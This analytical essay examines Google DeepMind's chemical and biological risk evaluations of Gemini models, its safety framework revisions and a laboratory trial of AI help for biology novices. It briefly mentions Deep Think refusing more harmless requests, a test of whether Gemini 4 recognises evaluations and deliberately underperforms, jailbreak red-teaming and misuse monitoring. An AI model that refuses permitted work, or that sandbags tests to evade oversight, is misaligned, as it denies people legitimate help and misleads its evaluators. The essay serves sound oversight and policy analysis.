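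*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared the June report with OpenAI's on o3 and Anthropic's on Claude 4, using STREAM, a checklist of what outsiders need to know to interpret a chemical or biological test. On their best-documented tests, Google at least partly met 5 of 19 applicable criteria, OpenAI 11 of 20 and Anthropic 11 of 23. Google did better than the others in one respect, giving labelled confidence intervals for its virology scores.

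The most important omission was a comparison with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead on three of the six question sets and plausibly within the margin of error on the others. The virology comparison favors the model, because the experts took a harder version of the test. A model roughly level with experts on every set had therefore not triggered Google's CBRN alert. This is consistent with Google's view that the knowledge in these tests is necessary but not sufficient for causing harm, but it also means higher scores alone were unlikely to trigger the alert.

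### The tests of Deep Think

Google's framework provides for extra testing of any top model that may show an exceptional increase in capability. Google ran the full set of tests on Deep Think because of "exceptional differences" from the Gemini 2.5 Pro models it had already tested. Deep Think scored 34.8 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, compared with 21.6 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, Deep Think scored 60.7 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6 per cent.

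Google tested a preliminary version of Deep Think whose prompt and server settings differed slightly from the public version's, and did not think the differences mattered. It did not specify whether the tested version could search the web during the CBRN tests, as the public version could. This could be significant because the experts who tried ChatGPT agent two weeks earlier were most concerned about its ability to find and combine sources.

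The multiple-choice questions came from the same three externally developed tests that Google used in June. Google shuffled the answer options over 100 runs of each set and averaged the results. Deep Think beat the best earlier Gemini model on every set. Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro's gains "statistically higher" in June but did not use that phrase for Deep Think, so some of the new gains may be small.

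For the open-ended questions, Google reused the prompts it had given earlier models. Experts found Deep Think's answers often more detailed and sometimes more accurate, and in some fields more precise and realistic, but the model still did not "consistently or completely" enable progress through all the key steps. Google had used almost the same words about Gemini 2.5 Pro in June and concluded that it was below the CCL, but in August it did not draw that conclusion about Deep Think.

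| Evidence on CBRN | Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | statistically higher than the best earlier Gemini model on every set | higher than the best earlier Gemini model on every set |
| Open-ended questions | often detailed and accurate, but did not enable every key step | more detailed, sometimes more accurate, but did not enable every key step |
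| Google's expert red-teaming | none reported | 15 experts; substantial uplift in some stages |
| Outside testers | too general or not detailed enough to act on | interim: sometimes actionable, with errors |
| Alert threshold | not reached | reached |
| CCL | not reached | more evaluation needed |

### What the experts and outside testers found

The main new evidence came from a red-teaming exercise with 15 experts, eight from Google and seven from outside. They worked through attack scenarios from beginning to end, considering what an attacker with few resources would need at each stage. Google then asked them how much more likely a motivated attacker would be to succeed with the model, and how much time it would save. Their estimates of the chance of success without the model varied, but they judged that the model was substantially more helpful than web search in some parts of the process.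 Google gave this exercise and the model's general capabilities as its main reasons for deciding that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold.

Google chose the scenarios partly because earlier tests had shown signs of concern, so the results may overstate how much Deep Think would help an attacker on average. This bias is reasonable in a warning system, because a real attacker would also choose the approach where the model helped most.

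Uplift at some stages of an attack could increase the overall danger greatly or negligibly. Suppose an attack has five steps, all of which must succeed, and an attacker has an independent 30 per cent chance at each. The chance of completing the attack is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24 per cent. If a model raises the chance to 60 per cent at two of the steps, the overall chance becomes 0.6² × 0.3³, or about 0.97 per cent, which is four times as high but still means the attacker fails about 99 times in 100.

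The gain is fourfold as a ratio but less than one percentage point as a difference. Google did not publish the experts' estimates or specify which measure it used, and the CCL's "substantial increase in ability" could refer to either. If one of the other steps is practically impossible for the attacker, help with the rest makes almost no difference. Google similarly wrote that such attacks are prone to failure and require restricted tools and materials as well as specialised knowledge.

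Outside testers had only interim findings when Google released the model. They found that Deep Think was good at breaking down complex questions, planned better than its predecessors, and sometimes gave specific answers that an attacker could act on. But its answers varied, and some contained mistakes that only someone with expert knowledge would notice. A beginner might not notice such a mistake before it ruined the work. This is evidence against Deep Think having reached the CCL, but it isn't conclusive, because the CCL's definition describes attackers by their resources, and a trained scientist with little money could catch the mistakes.

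Google reported no similar exercise with experts for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it is unclear how much of the change between June and August came from a more capable model and how much from a more probing test. Both probably contributed. Deep Think was clearly stronger at general reasoning, and experts are more likely to identify uplift when asked directly about an attacker's chances than when asked to grade separate answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro might have come closer to the alert threshold if Google had tested it the same way.

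### Reaching the alert threshold and reaching the CCL

Google decided that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for CBRN Uplift Level 1. It said it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical Capability Level (CCL) itself, and that this question required further study.

These statements are compatible, but they make different claims. An alert means only that a model may reach the CCL before the next round of tests, so Google can issue one while being confident that the model is still below that level. In the same card, Google found that Deep Think had met the alert threshold for cyber uplift but had not reached the matching CCL, because it still struggled with the harder challenges, solving 4 of 12 on the test most relevant to that level. For CBRN weapons, Google issued an alert but made no finding about whether the model had reached the CCL.

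A company might want to study a model further even if it thought the model had very probably not reached a CCL. Saying that it cannot rule this out suggests that the remaining doubt is large enough to act on, and Google gave this as its reason for adding safeguards. But Google did not say how probable it thought it was that Deep Think had reached a CCL. The framework then in force had no category for a model that might have reached one, so Google went beyond its text in treating Deep Think this cautiously.

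Some coverage blurred these distinctions. The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* reported that the model "may have reached" the alert threshold, which understates what Google found. The article then overstated the danger by explaining that, in practice, this meant the model could give poorly resourced people enough knowledge to significantly help them develop weapons of mass destruction. That is close to the definition of the CCL, and Google had not found that the model had reached it.

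Google's announcement, *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app*, did little to prevent such confusion. Google wrote that it was "taking a deeper look" at the risks of more capable models and implementing planned mitigations for critical capability levels. It mentioned neither CBRN weapons nor the alert, and referred readers to the model card for details. The card was at least ready on the day of release, a clear improvement on the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

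The alert also came later than Google's system was supposed to deliver it. An alert set well below a dangerous level should normally go off while the company can still be confident that the model is below that level. On 17 June, Google had written that, based on its results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, models developed before the next regular round of tests were unlikely to reach the CBRN CCL. About six weeks later, it announced that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold and that it could not rule out that the model had reached the CCL.

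Google had only called the outcome unlikely in June, so its forecast was not necessarily wrong. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) later recorded that Deep Think had not reached the CCL. But in August the safety margin did not give Google enough time to decide. Google's framework allows it to test more often or move its alert thresholds if progress makes the margin too small, but Google announced neither step for CBRN in the Deep Think card.

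### The safeguards and who could use the model

To design its safeguards, Google first studied how an attacker with few resources might cause mass casualties. Experts inside and outside the company identified the bottlenecks in each kind of attack. Google then added safeguards to the model and the surrounding system to stop Deep Think from giving answers that would materially help with a CBRN attack. It said it could update these safeguards quickly when it discovered a new form of misuse.

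Google backed up these measures with offline monitoring, which reviewed conversations after they had taken place. An automated process flagged possible misuse, and human reviewers, including CBRN specialists, examined the flagged prompts and answers. Offline monitoring cannot stop a dangerous answer from reaching the user, but it let Google use slower and more powerful methods than were practical while a user waited. If reviewers confirmed serious misuse, Google could disable the account. Red teams also tested the protections, including against universal jailbreaks, and Google used their findings to improve them.

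Google's argument for these layers resembled OpenAI's for ChatGPT agent. Making a weapon takes a long time, so an attacker would need many conversations, and each one would give Google another chance to detect and stop the attempt. Google cited its usage limits as part of this defence, and such limits help when monitoring is slow. If a user could send only ten prompts a day, for example, 100 attempts to get forbidden information would take ten days, giving reviewers time to act.

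Google did limit access considerably. It announced Deep Think in May, then gave it to a small group of trusted testers while it ran more safety checks, according to Android Central's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think is finally heading to Google AI Ultra users*. On 1 August it opened the model only to Google AI Ultra subscribers, who paid $250 a month (Willison, 2025, *Deep Think in the Gemini app*) and got a fixed number of prompts a day in the Gemini app. The price would not deter a serious attacker, but it kept the number of users down and made replacing a banned account more expensive.

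Google gave a small group of mathematicians and academics a stronger version, the full model that had reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad and can take hours over a problem. It also planned to offer Deep Think to trusted testers through its developer interface within weeks. The CBRN results in the card came from a version close to the one in the app, so they may understate what the stronger model could do, although selecting its users was itself a safeguard.

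Google also wrote an internal safety case for the release, which its Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed before launch. The framework did not require this, because Google had not found that Deep Think had reached the CCL. The requirement also covers only public releases for production use without significant restrictions, so the limits on access might have exempted Deep Think anyway. The council is internal and also made the release decision, so nobody independent of Google is known to have judged the safety case.

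Google did not need to change its security for the release, because it had already aligned its protections with RAND's second security level, which Google recommends for CBRN Uplift Level 1. Google's framework refers to RAND's general principles for each level, not its list of concrete measures, so outsiders have little to check the claim against. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Stein-Perlman found the claim "totally credible" but thought that current models needed RAND's third level. He worried that well-resourced criminals might steal a model and then publish or sell it, putting it within reach of the people Google was worried about.

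Google found that Deep Think refused harmless requests more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. The CBRN safeguards may have contributed to this, but Google did not attribute it to them.

### What Google kept private

Google published much less about its CBRN decision than about the other risks it tested. For cyberattacks, it reported how many challenges Deep Think had solved at each level of difficulty. For the automation of AI research, it had said in June that the alert threshold was a specific average score, above human performance, on a set of tasks. For CBRN weapons, it did not disclose what result would trigger the alert, or whether the criterion was a score, an estimate of uplift or a collective judgement by experts.

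Google gave a reason for only one of these omissions, saying it withheld the details of its threat models to prevent misuse. This is a good reason, because a public list of the hardest steps in an attack, with notes on where a model helps, could be useful to an attacker. But it doesn't justify keeping everything else private. Google could have published the experts' average estimate of time saved, or the range of their estimates of an attacker's chances, without naming a scenario or a step. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had published its seven experts' average rating of their own success and the share of dangerous content that its monitor caught.

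The safety case is a harder example because a full account of how Google's filters work could help someone get around them, so it makes sense to keep the document internal. But Google could have published a summary of how often the model refused dangerous requests, how many jailbreaks the red teams found, and whether they had been fixed. It published none of these results. Stein-Perlman complained that the card contained almost no information about the safeguards, not even that Google used classifiers to block dangerous answers. He rated OpenAI's evidence as decent, though not a complete safety case. He also suspected that Google was mostly worried about biology, although its label covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons too.

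Without the alert criterion or the estimates, outsiders can't tell why Deep Think set off the alert when Gemini 2.5 Pro did not. Stein-Perlman had already criticised OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* for not explaining how their results supported their conclusions. Reed and colleagues found that none of the three companies had stated concretely what evidence would prove its conclusion wrong. In August, Google needed further study to decide whether Deep Think had reached the CCL, but it again did not say what result would settle the question, and the only part of the study it described was more outside testing.

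*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reported on 29 August that 60 British lawmakers had signed an open letter, published by PauseAI, that made some of the same criticisms. They objected to the delay in publishing Gemini 2.5 Pro's card, its lack of detail about outside testing, and Google's refusal to confirm whether government agencies had taken part. They wanted Google to publish safety results on a fixed timetable, to count a model as deployed as soon as the public could use it, and to name its outside testers. Such rules would have prevented the gap in March, when a preview reached the public before its card. They would have changed less for Deep Think, because its card was on time and the main problem was what it left out.

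Google DeepMind replied that it was meeting its public commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers had checked its models, including Gemini 2.5. In its June report, it had described its outside testers only as civil society and commercial organisations. Google had now answered a question it had avoided since April, but it did not say whether the institute had tested Deep Think or what the institute had found. Google's framework provides for sharing information with governments only if the company assesses that a model has reached a CCL and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. This provision did not clearly apply to Deep Think, because Google had not decided whether the model had reached the CCL and considered that its safeguards addressed the risks it had identified.

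## Gemini 3 Pro and after: Google's finding that the level was not reached

Google published its conclusion about Deep Think in November 2025, in the safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, its next major model. Google wrote that it had at first been unable to rule out that Deep Think had reached CBRN Uplift Level 1, but that its "subsequent analysis confirmed that the CCL was not met". Gemini 3 Pro also did not reach the level or the lower alert threshold. Google kept its CBRN safeguards on the new model as a precaution.

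Google reported its finding on Deep Think in a single sentence, without describing the analysis, naming a test that decided the question, or saying what the outside testers, who had given only interim findings in August, eventually concluded. It had also rewritten its definition of the level in September, between the two statements. The lower finding could therefore come from better evidence or from a different standard, and the results for Gemini 3 Pro are the main public material for judging which.

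### What the tests of Gemini 3 Pro found

Gemini 3 Pro seems to know at least as much biology as Deep Think. Google found statistically significant gains on LAB-Bench's multiple-choice questions. The most notable gain was on Cloning Scenarios, which covers joining pieces of DNA in the laboratory and where Deep Think had been the best earlier model. Scores did not change significantly on SecureBio's virology test, which Ho and Berg considered the most informative of the public question sets. Neither score fell, so these tests can't explain why Google worried less about Gemini 3 Pro than about Deep Think.

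The reassuring results came from tests of how much the model helps an attacker, rather than how much it knows. Google asked open-ended questions, some over several turns, that covered attackers with different resources, equipment and aims. The answers were mostly accurate, but they added little to what was already on the web and lacked the detail that an attacker with low or medium resources would need to act. Where experts saw uplift, it was mainly time saved.

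For the red-teaming, experts wrote attack scenarios and divided them into stages. Each stage came with a short summary of what a person could find using only the internet, and the experts tried to get the model to provide more than that. They found minimal uplift in all four CBRN fields. In biology, chemistry and radiology, the model helped largely by compiling public information quickly. Its nuclear answers were generally accurate and actionable, but contained little not already on the web.

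In August, 15 experts had judged Deep Think substantially more helpful than web search at some stages of an attack. Some of the difference may come from the written baseline. It keeps experts from underestimating the web and gives them the same point of comparison, whereas the August experts had disagreed about an attacker's chances without the model. But whoever wrote the summaries had already found the relevant sources and discarded the bad ones. A beginner would have to do that alone, so a comparison with a finished summary would miss the help a model gives by doing it.

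The outside testers' results were similar. Those working on chemistry and biology ran their own scenarios and concluded that Gemini 3 Pro might save technically trained users time, but that it helped less-trained people minimally and sometimes hindered them. This is plausible, because the outside testers of Deep Think had also found mistakes that only an expert would notice. Those working on radiological and nuclear risks rated the model's potential for misuse "moderate", the second-lowest point on a four-point scale, and thought its answers were too incomplete to provide significant uplift. Google also considered preliminary results from a laboratory trial of earlier models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro.

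Google judged that the time Gemini 3 Pro would save was not enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale. That is reasonable if the savings are small, but saving time can also let an attacker make more attempts. Suppose an attacker has one year, and each attempt takes four months and has a 1 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is about 3 per cent. If a model cuts each attempt to three months, the attacker can make four, and the chance rises by about a third, to 3.9 per cent, even though each attempt is no more likely to succeed. Google did not publish the experts' estimates of how much time the model would save.

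Two details of the testing also affect how reliable the results are. Google ran the full set of tests on a similar, earlier version of the model, then ran limited tests on the final version to check for changes that would require repeating the full set. The CBRN part of the report does not specify whether the experts used a version without safeguards, as they had with Deep Think, so some of the vague answers may reflect refusals.

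### From help with protocols to expected harm

Google published version 3 of its Frontier Safety Framework on 22 September 2025, just over seven weeks after it announced the Deep Think alert. Google kept the name CBRN Uplift Level 1 but changed almost every part of the level's definition.

| Element | Version 2 (February 2025) | Version 3 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | "a low-resourced actor" | "low to medium resourced actors" |
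| How much help | "significantly assist" | "uplift" |
| Help with what | "dual-use scientific protocols" | "reference scenarios" |
| What must follow | "a substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event" | "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| Compared with what | a person not using generative AI | a baseline without generative AI |

Some of these changes make the level easier to reach. Version 3 covers better-resourced attackers, and it no longer requires the help to be significant or the increase to be substantial. The last part of the definition makes the level harder to reach, because it depends on what would probably happen in the world and not only on what a person would be able to do.

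For one kind of attack, the additional expected harm from a model is roughly the number of people who would try it, times the rise in each one's chance of success, times the harm a success would cause. In the five-step attack used as an example for Deep Think, the model raised an attacker's chance of success from 0.24 to 0.97 per cent. Under version 2, this fourfold rise could well count as a "substantial increase in ability". Under version 3, if a success would kill 10,000 people, the model adds about 73 expected deaths per attempt, and whether this amounts to severe harm depends on how many people would try.

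The new definition can also be the stricter of the two. Suppose a better-resourced group's chance of success rises from 20 to 25 per cent. Under the old definition, an increase of only a quarter might not have counted as substantial, and the group might not have counted as low-resourced. But the increase adds 500 expected deaths per attempt, about seven times as many as in the other case. The wording alone therefore does not show whether Google raised or lowered the threshold.

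The phrase "additional expected harm at severe scale" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the total expected harm must be severe, or any increase in the expected harm from attacks that would be severe if they succeeded. The 73 deaths might be too few on the first reading but would certainly count on the second. Google did not define severe scale in the framework, and the November report doesn't resolve the ambiguity.

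Both readings depend on numbers that nobody knows well. For the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google used public literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own specialists to decide which scenarios mattered and how much harm each might cause. It called the resulting estimates "highly uncertain" because there is so little precedent, and used them mainly to rank scenarios and roughly gauge the additional harm. Under the old definition, experts could answer a narrower question by examining the model's responses. The new definition is closer to what people care about, but applying it depends more on assumptions about attackers.

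The reference scenarios are Google's own, and a model counts as reaching the level only if it provides uplift in one of them. If Google overlooked a type of attack, even considerable help with it would not count. Google said it would keep looking for other scenarios, but it has not published a list.

Version 3 kept the baseline of no generative AI, but only for deciding whether a model has reached the level. When Google decides whether a model at that level is safe to release, version 3 lets it consider what other public models can already do. If a competitor's equally capable model has weak safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk and needs less protection, even if its model is well above the level.

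Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, explained that Google had sharpened its definitions "to identify the critical threats that warrant the most rigorous governance" and would continue to apply safeguards before a model reached a CCL. The sharper definitions suggest that Google wanted to reserve the level for the worst cases, which in practice would mean a higher bar. Seven months later, Google created a lower level for less extreme harm, which supports that reading.

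### New evidence or a new yardstick

An outsider trying to tell the two explanations apart would want to see both models judged under both versions of the framework, but Google has published each model's alert result under only one version.

| Model | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | alert threshold reached | none reported |
| Gemini 3 Pro | none reported | alert threshold not reached |

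The model and the standard both changed, so either could account for the difference. If Google had assessed Deep Think under version 3, or Gemini 3 Pro under version 2, the comparison would be much clearer. Similarly, when statistical agencies change how they calculate an index, they publish both the old and new series for a time.

Google's own explanation suggests that Gemini 3 Pro's lower rating came from a change in how the company assessed risk. Google introduced the result by describing the updated framework as "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm", and wrote that its new methods assess additional harm more directly and no longer focus mainly on capability in isolation. The multiple-choice scores also suggest this, since Gemini 3 Pro scored as well as or better than Deep Think but received a lower rating.

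But the evidence about help would probably have been reassuring under the old wording too. If experts find minimal uplift compared with the web at every stage, it is hard to argue that the model can "significantly assist" anyone. The change of standard may therefore not explain why the newer model seemed to offer attackers less help than Deep Think. Deep Think spends longer on each problem and explores several approaches at once, which may have produced more detailed answers. Gemini 3 Pro may also have withheld more, or the written baselines may have made the same amount of help look smaller. Google's report does not include enough information to choose between these explanations.

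Version 3 also rewrote the cyber level around "additional expected harm at severe scale", yet Google found that Gemini 3 Pro still met the cyber alert threshold. This is partial evidence that the new framework did not simply make alerts disappear. However, Google published more about its cyber results than its CBRN results. It reported that Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard cyber challenges, up from 6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, although it solved none of 13 newer ones from start to finish. For CBRN weapons, Google published neither a comparable score nor the criterion for the alert, so nobody outside the company can check how far below the threshold Gemini 3 Pro was.

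The finding on Deep Think concerns the CCL, not the alert. Google credited "analysis" and mentioned the updated framework only in the next sentence, which is about Gemini 3 Pro. This suggests that Google finished the study it had promised in August and judged the model by the definition then in force, in which case the finding rested on new evidence. But Google never specified which definition it used, and the preceding paragraph describes the new method as the one it now applies. The safest conclusion is that Google resolved its doubt to the satisfaction of its own experts, but outsiders cannot repeat the reasoning.

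The August decision still looks sensible. Google took precautions while it was uncertain, then looked further and concluded that the model had been below the level. The precautions were not a mistake just because they turned out to be unnecessary. But other companies could learn much more from this example if Google had explained what resolved the doubt.

### The safety margin and "cannot rule out"

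The Gemini 3 Pro report describes a category that Google did not have in August, for models that might have reached a CCL. In its assessments, Google allows a safety margin for several kinds of uncertainty, including the limits of its threat models and tests. If it cannot exclude that a model has reached the level, it labels the model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and applies safeguards accordingly.

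The alert threshold allows for progress before the next round of tests, while this margin allows for error in judging the current model. If Google cannot rule out that a model is already at the level, it also cannot rule out that the model will be there by the next round of tests, so the model should also have set off the alert. By placing Gemini 3 Pro below the alert threshold, Google therefore expressed considerable confidence that the model was not at the level, even allowing for errors in testing, and would not reach it soon.

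The evidence supports a slightly weaker conclusion than that the level was not reached. Google described its task as deciding whether it could rule out additional expected harm at severe scale, but it wrote in summary that its results "do not show evidence" that Gemini 3 Pro would provide the uplift required. A lack of evidence rules out that uplift only if the tests would have detected it, which is why a safety margin is needed. Google acknowledged that such tests are "highly uncertain proxies for actual harm", especially where laboratory know-how matters. It may have made a large allowance for this, but it did not publish the size of the margin or what results would have used it up.

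The new designation also does not appear in version 3 or version 3.1 of Google's framework for CBRN weapons. Version 3 treats a model as acceptable if no CCL "is reached", and requires safeguards and a safety case if one has been. It has no rule for a model in between. Mitigating "accordingly" most plausibly means treating the model as though it had reached the level, as Google largely did with Deep Think, but no written rule requires Google to do so again.

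Because Google had found Gemini 3 Pro to be below the level, version 3 of the framework allowed the company to release the model without special CBRN protections. Google chose to keep them, which was more cautious than the framework required. Since the protections are voluntary, Google could remove them without breaking any commitment in the framework.

### Version 3.1 and the lower level

On 17 April 2026, Google revised the framework again, announcing the change in two paragraphs added to its September post. The main addition was the Tracked Capability Level (TCL), which covers harm that is serious but less extreme than the harm a CCL covers. A model reaches the CBRN TCL if it gives attackers with low or medium resources uplift that creates a "material risk of CBRN attacks that could result in significant but not severe harm". Google gave no figures, but presumably an attack that killed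 dozens of people would be significant and one that killed thousands would be severe.

A TCL and an alert threshold both sit below the CCL. Reaching an alert threshold means that a more dangerous capability may be on its way, whereas a TCL marks a capability that is dangerous enough to need attention already, even if the model never improves. When a model reaches the CBRN TCL, Google must develop safeguards and assess the remaining risk, and the appropriate governance body must find that risk acceptable before an external release. The requirements are lighter than for a CCL, since Google doesn't have to write a safety case and recommends no particular level of security against model theft.

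If version 3 did make the CCL harder to reach, the TCL partly makes up for it. A model that gives attackers real help, but not enough to add expected harm on a severe scale, would have been below every formal level in November 2025. Since April 2026, it could trigger a risk assessment. The TCL would have been particularly useful in a case like Deep Think's.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, welcomed the new level and recommended that other companies consider something similar. But it criticised Google for not explaining how significant and severe harm differ in practice, since the two CBRN definitions differ only in that word. It also faulted the new governance section for not specifying who makes which decisions, who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. Version 2 named three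 councils that could approve a response plan, whereas version 3.1 refers only to "the appropriate governance function".

Google also raised the security it recommends for any model that reaches a misuse CCL, from RAND's second level to what it calls Security Level 2+. The additional measures are meant to protect against insiders and well-resourced attackers outside government. They include teams dedicated to insider threats, background checks on staff with sensitive access, and security teams on call around the clock. This partly addresses Stein-Perlman's worry about well-resourced criminals, although he had wanted RAND's third level, which Google still reserves for models that speed up AI research.

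Google kept its old explanation that the attackers who would gain most from such a model are unlikely to be able to steal it. That reasoning supports the old security level better than the new one. The extra measures make most sense if Google now accepts that a thief could pass the model on.

### Moving the alert threshold

Version 3.1 also changed what Google may do after an alert. In version 3, if a model had reached an alert threshold but was still "quite distant" from the CCL, Google could respond with extra testing to learn when stronger safeguards became necessary. In version 3.1, if Google judges that the model is distant from the CCL and its risks are acceptable, the response plan may include updating the alert threshold. The framework already let Google widen the margin between the threshold and the CCL if it had become too small, but after an alert on a distant model, the obvious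 adjustment would be to narrow it.

There is a good case for correcting the alert threshold in light of later results, which should make it more accurate over time. If a model nowhere near the CCL sets off the alert, every later model probably will too, and the alert will no longer be informative. Deep Think might seem to be an example, because it reached the threshold and Google later found that it had not reached the CCL.

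But Deep Think also shows the danger of raising the threshold. Its alert came too late for Google to tell whether the model was already at the level, and raising the threshold because the model turned out to be below the level would shorten the warning further. A company could make this mistake if it saw that the alarm was false but didn't ask how long it had taken to find out.

The people who move the threshold have an interest in where it goes, since an alert creates work and may delay a release. The framework does not require Google to publish a change, obtain outside approval or record the previous threshold. The CBRN threshold was never public, so outsiders would not notice if Google moved it. Version 3.1 limits the option by tying it to a finding that the model is distant from the CCL, but Google makes that finding too. The new glossary describes alert thresholds as set "marginally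 earlier" than CCLs, which may leave little room between them.

Version 3.1 also narrowed the conditions for a full assessment. Under version 3, Google reassessed a later version of a model if it had meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. Under version 3.1, it does so only if the improvement could also undermine Google's reasons for considering the model acceptable. This prevents needless repetition, but Google has to predict the result of an assessment to decide whether to carry one out. Google may also skip the assessment for low-risk releases, such as a release to a small number of trusted testers, if a governance body accepts the remaining risk.

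### From Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 4

According to a summary of the model card on the website ConductAtlas, Google kept its CBRN and cyber safeguards active on the next version, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and ran additional tests of the model's ability to help with cyberattacks because Gemini 3 Pro had reached the alert threshold for that risk. In the card, Google relied on the "safety buffer", the reasoning that a model is acceptable if it has not reached an alert threshold.

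Confidence based on an earlier model can fade quickly, as it already had with Deep Think, even though Google's June 2025 forecast eventually held. That is a reason to value the safeguards Google kept on Gemini 3.1 Pro more than the inference that they were unnecessary.

Google spreads the information across linked documents, so it takes some patience to follow the finding from one model to the next. The Gemini 3.1 Pro card refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for the rules on acceptable use. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) likewise referred readers to the Gemini 3.5 Flash card for the limitations of a robotics model.

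Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, devotes about twelve pages to CBRN risks, compared with about three for Gemini 3 Pro. It assesses the model separately against the CCL and the TCL, as version 3.1 requires. A model that has not reached the CCL may still have reached the lower TCL, so "CCL not reached" no longer means that Google found nothing to manage.

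The CBRN assessment also covers whether the model recognises tests and deliberately underperforms. This was less of a concern in November 2025, when Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had solved 3 of 11 challenges measuring its awareness of its own situation.

The Argon report has a chapter on safeguards, with one part on how well they cover CBRN risks and another on how well they resist jailbreaks in chemistry and biology. Google had published no test results on either for Deep Think.

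Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, announced Google's newest model on 10 November for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers, a much wider release than Deep Think's. Under version 3.1, Carbon automatically needs a full assessment only if it counts as a new model. Google treats versions as the same model if their abilities come mainly from the same original training run, and a new version needs a full assessment only if it has improved enough to cast doubt on the earlier conclusions.

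## Trials of whether 2025 models help novices

The laboratory trial that Google considered when it assessed Gemini 3 Pro was already under way when OpenAI released ChatGPT agent and Google released Deep Think. Panoplia Laboratories, a research non-profit since renamed Active Site, ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. The Frontier Model Forum coordinated the trial and paid part of the cost. Righetti, who had called in 2024 for a trial hard enough that a positive result would convince most people, was one of its senior authors. Earlier public studies of novices in a real laboratory had at most ten participants or were short.

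### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 153 participants, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological science. The team randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone, with AI tools blocked. Everyone first had four hours of training in how to use models.

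Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, with no teaching except on safety. They received goals but no protocols, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The five tasks model the laboratory work of rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence, although the team used low-risk materials and kept the tasks separate. Before the trial began, the team chose as its main measure the share of people who completed all three "core" tasks, which were cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

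The team used versions of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic models that had no safety classifiers. Active Site's plain-language summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, gives the success rates for the individual tasks.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% |
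| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The group with models did slightly worse on the main measure. The risk ratio, which is the success rate with models divided by the rate without them, was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If about 6.6 per cent of novices succeed without models, that interval is compatible with a success rate from under 2 per cent to about 17 per cent with them. The trial therefore found no sign of a large effect on the whole sequence, but it can't rule out a doubling of the success rate.

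The interval is wide because very few participants succeeded. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them. At the rate observed without models, the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

The other measures mostly favoured the models. Participants who had them succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80 per cent of those with models succeeded at that task, compared with 62.5 per cent of those without. This difference was statistically significant (P = 0.025), but it is weaker evidence than it appears because the test looked only for a benefit and the team did not correct for testing several tasks. The group with models also got further at 21 of the 22 smaller steps the team tracked.

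Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model after seeing how few people had finished. They estimated that models raise the success rate on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They concluded that mid-2025 models did not substantially increase novices' completion of complex laboratory work but did provide a modest benefit.

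That estimate applies to one task at a time, and small gains can multiply over a sequence. If a model multiplied the success rate by 1.42 on each of three independent tasks, it would nearly triple the chance of completing all three. Direct measurement of the whole sequence showed no such gain, but with only nine successes in total, it could easily have missed a gain of that size.

The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because the team supplied the laboratory and the materials, simplified the cloning, and chose a virus that is easier to make than influenza. It was harder in others, because participants had only eight weeks, could use the models only during sessions, and could not study at home. A determined person might take much longer and learn to use the models better.

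### How much the models' mistakes mattered

Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models came to think the models had helped them less, while people without them came to think models would have helped them more. One explanation is that laboratory skill is tacit and therefore hard to teach through text. Cell culture doesn't fit that explanation well, because people usually learn the skills it requires from a mentor, yet more than half of those with only the internet succeeded at it. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, a post for SecureBio, Jia, Bostock and Mak warn biosecurity professionals not to rely on inexperience as a protection.

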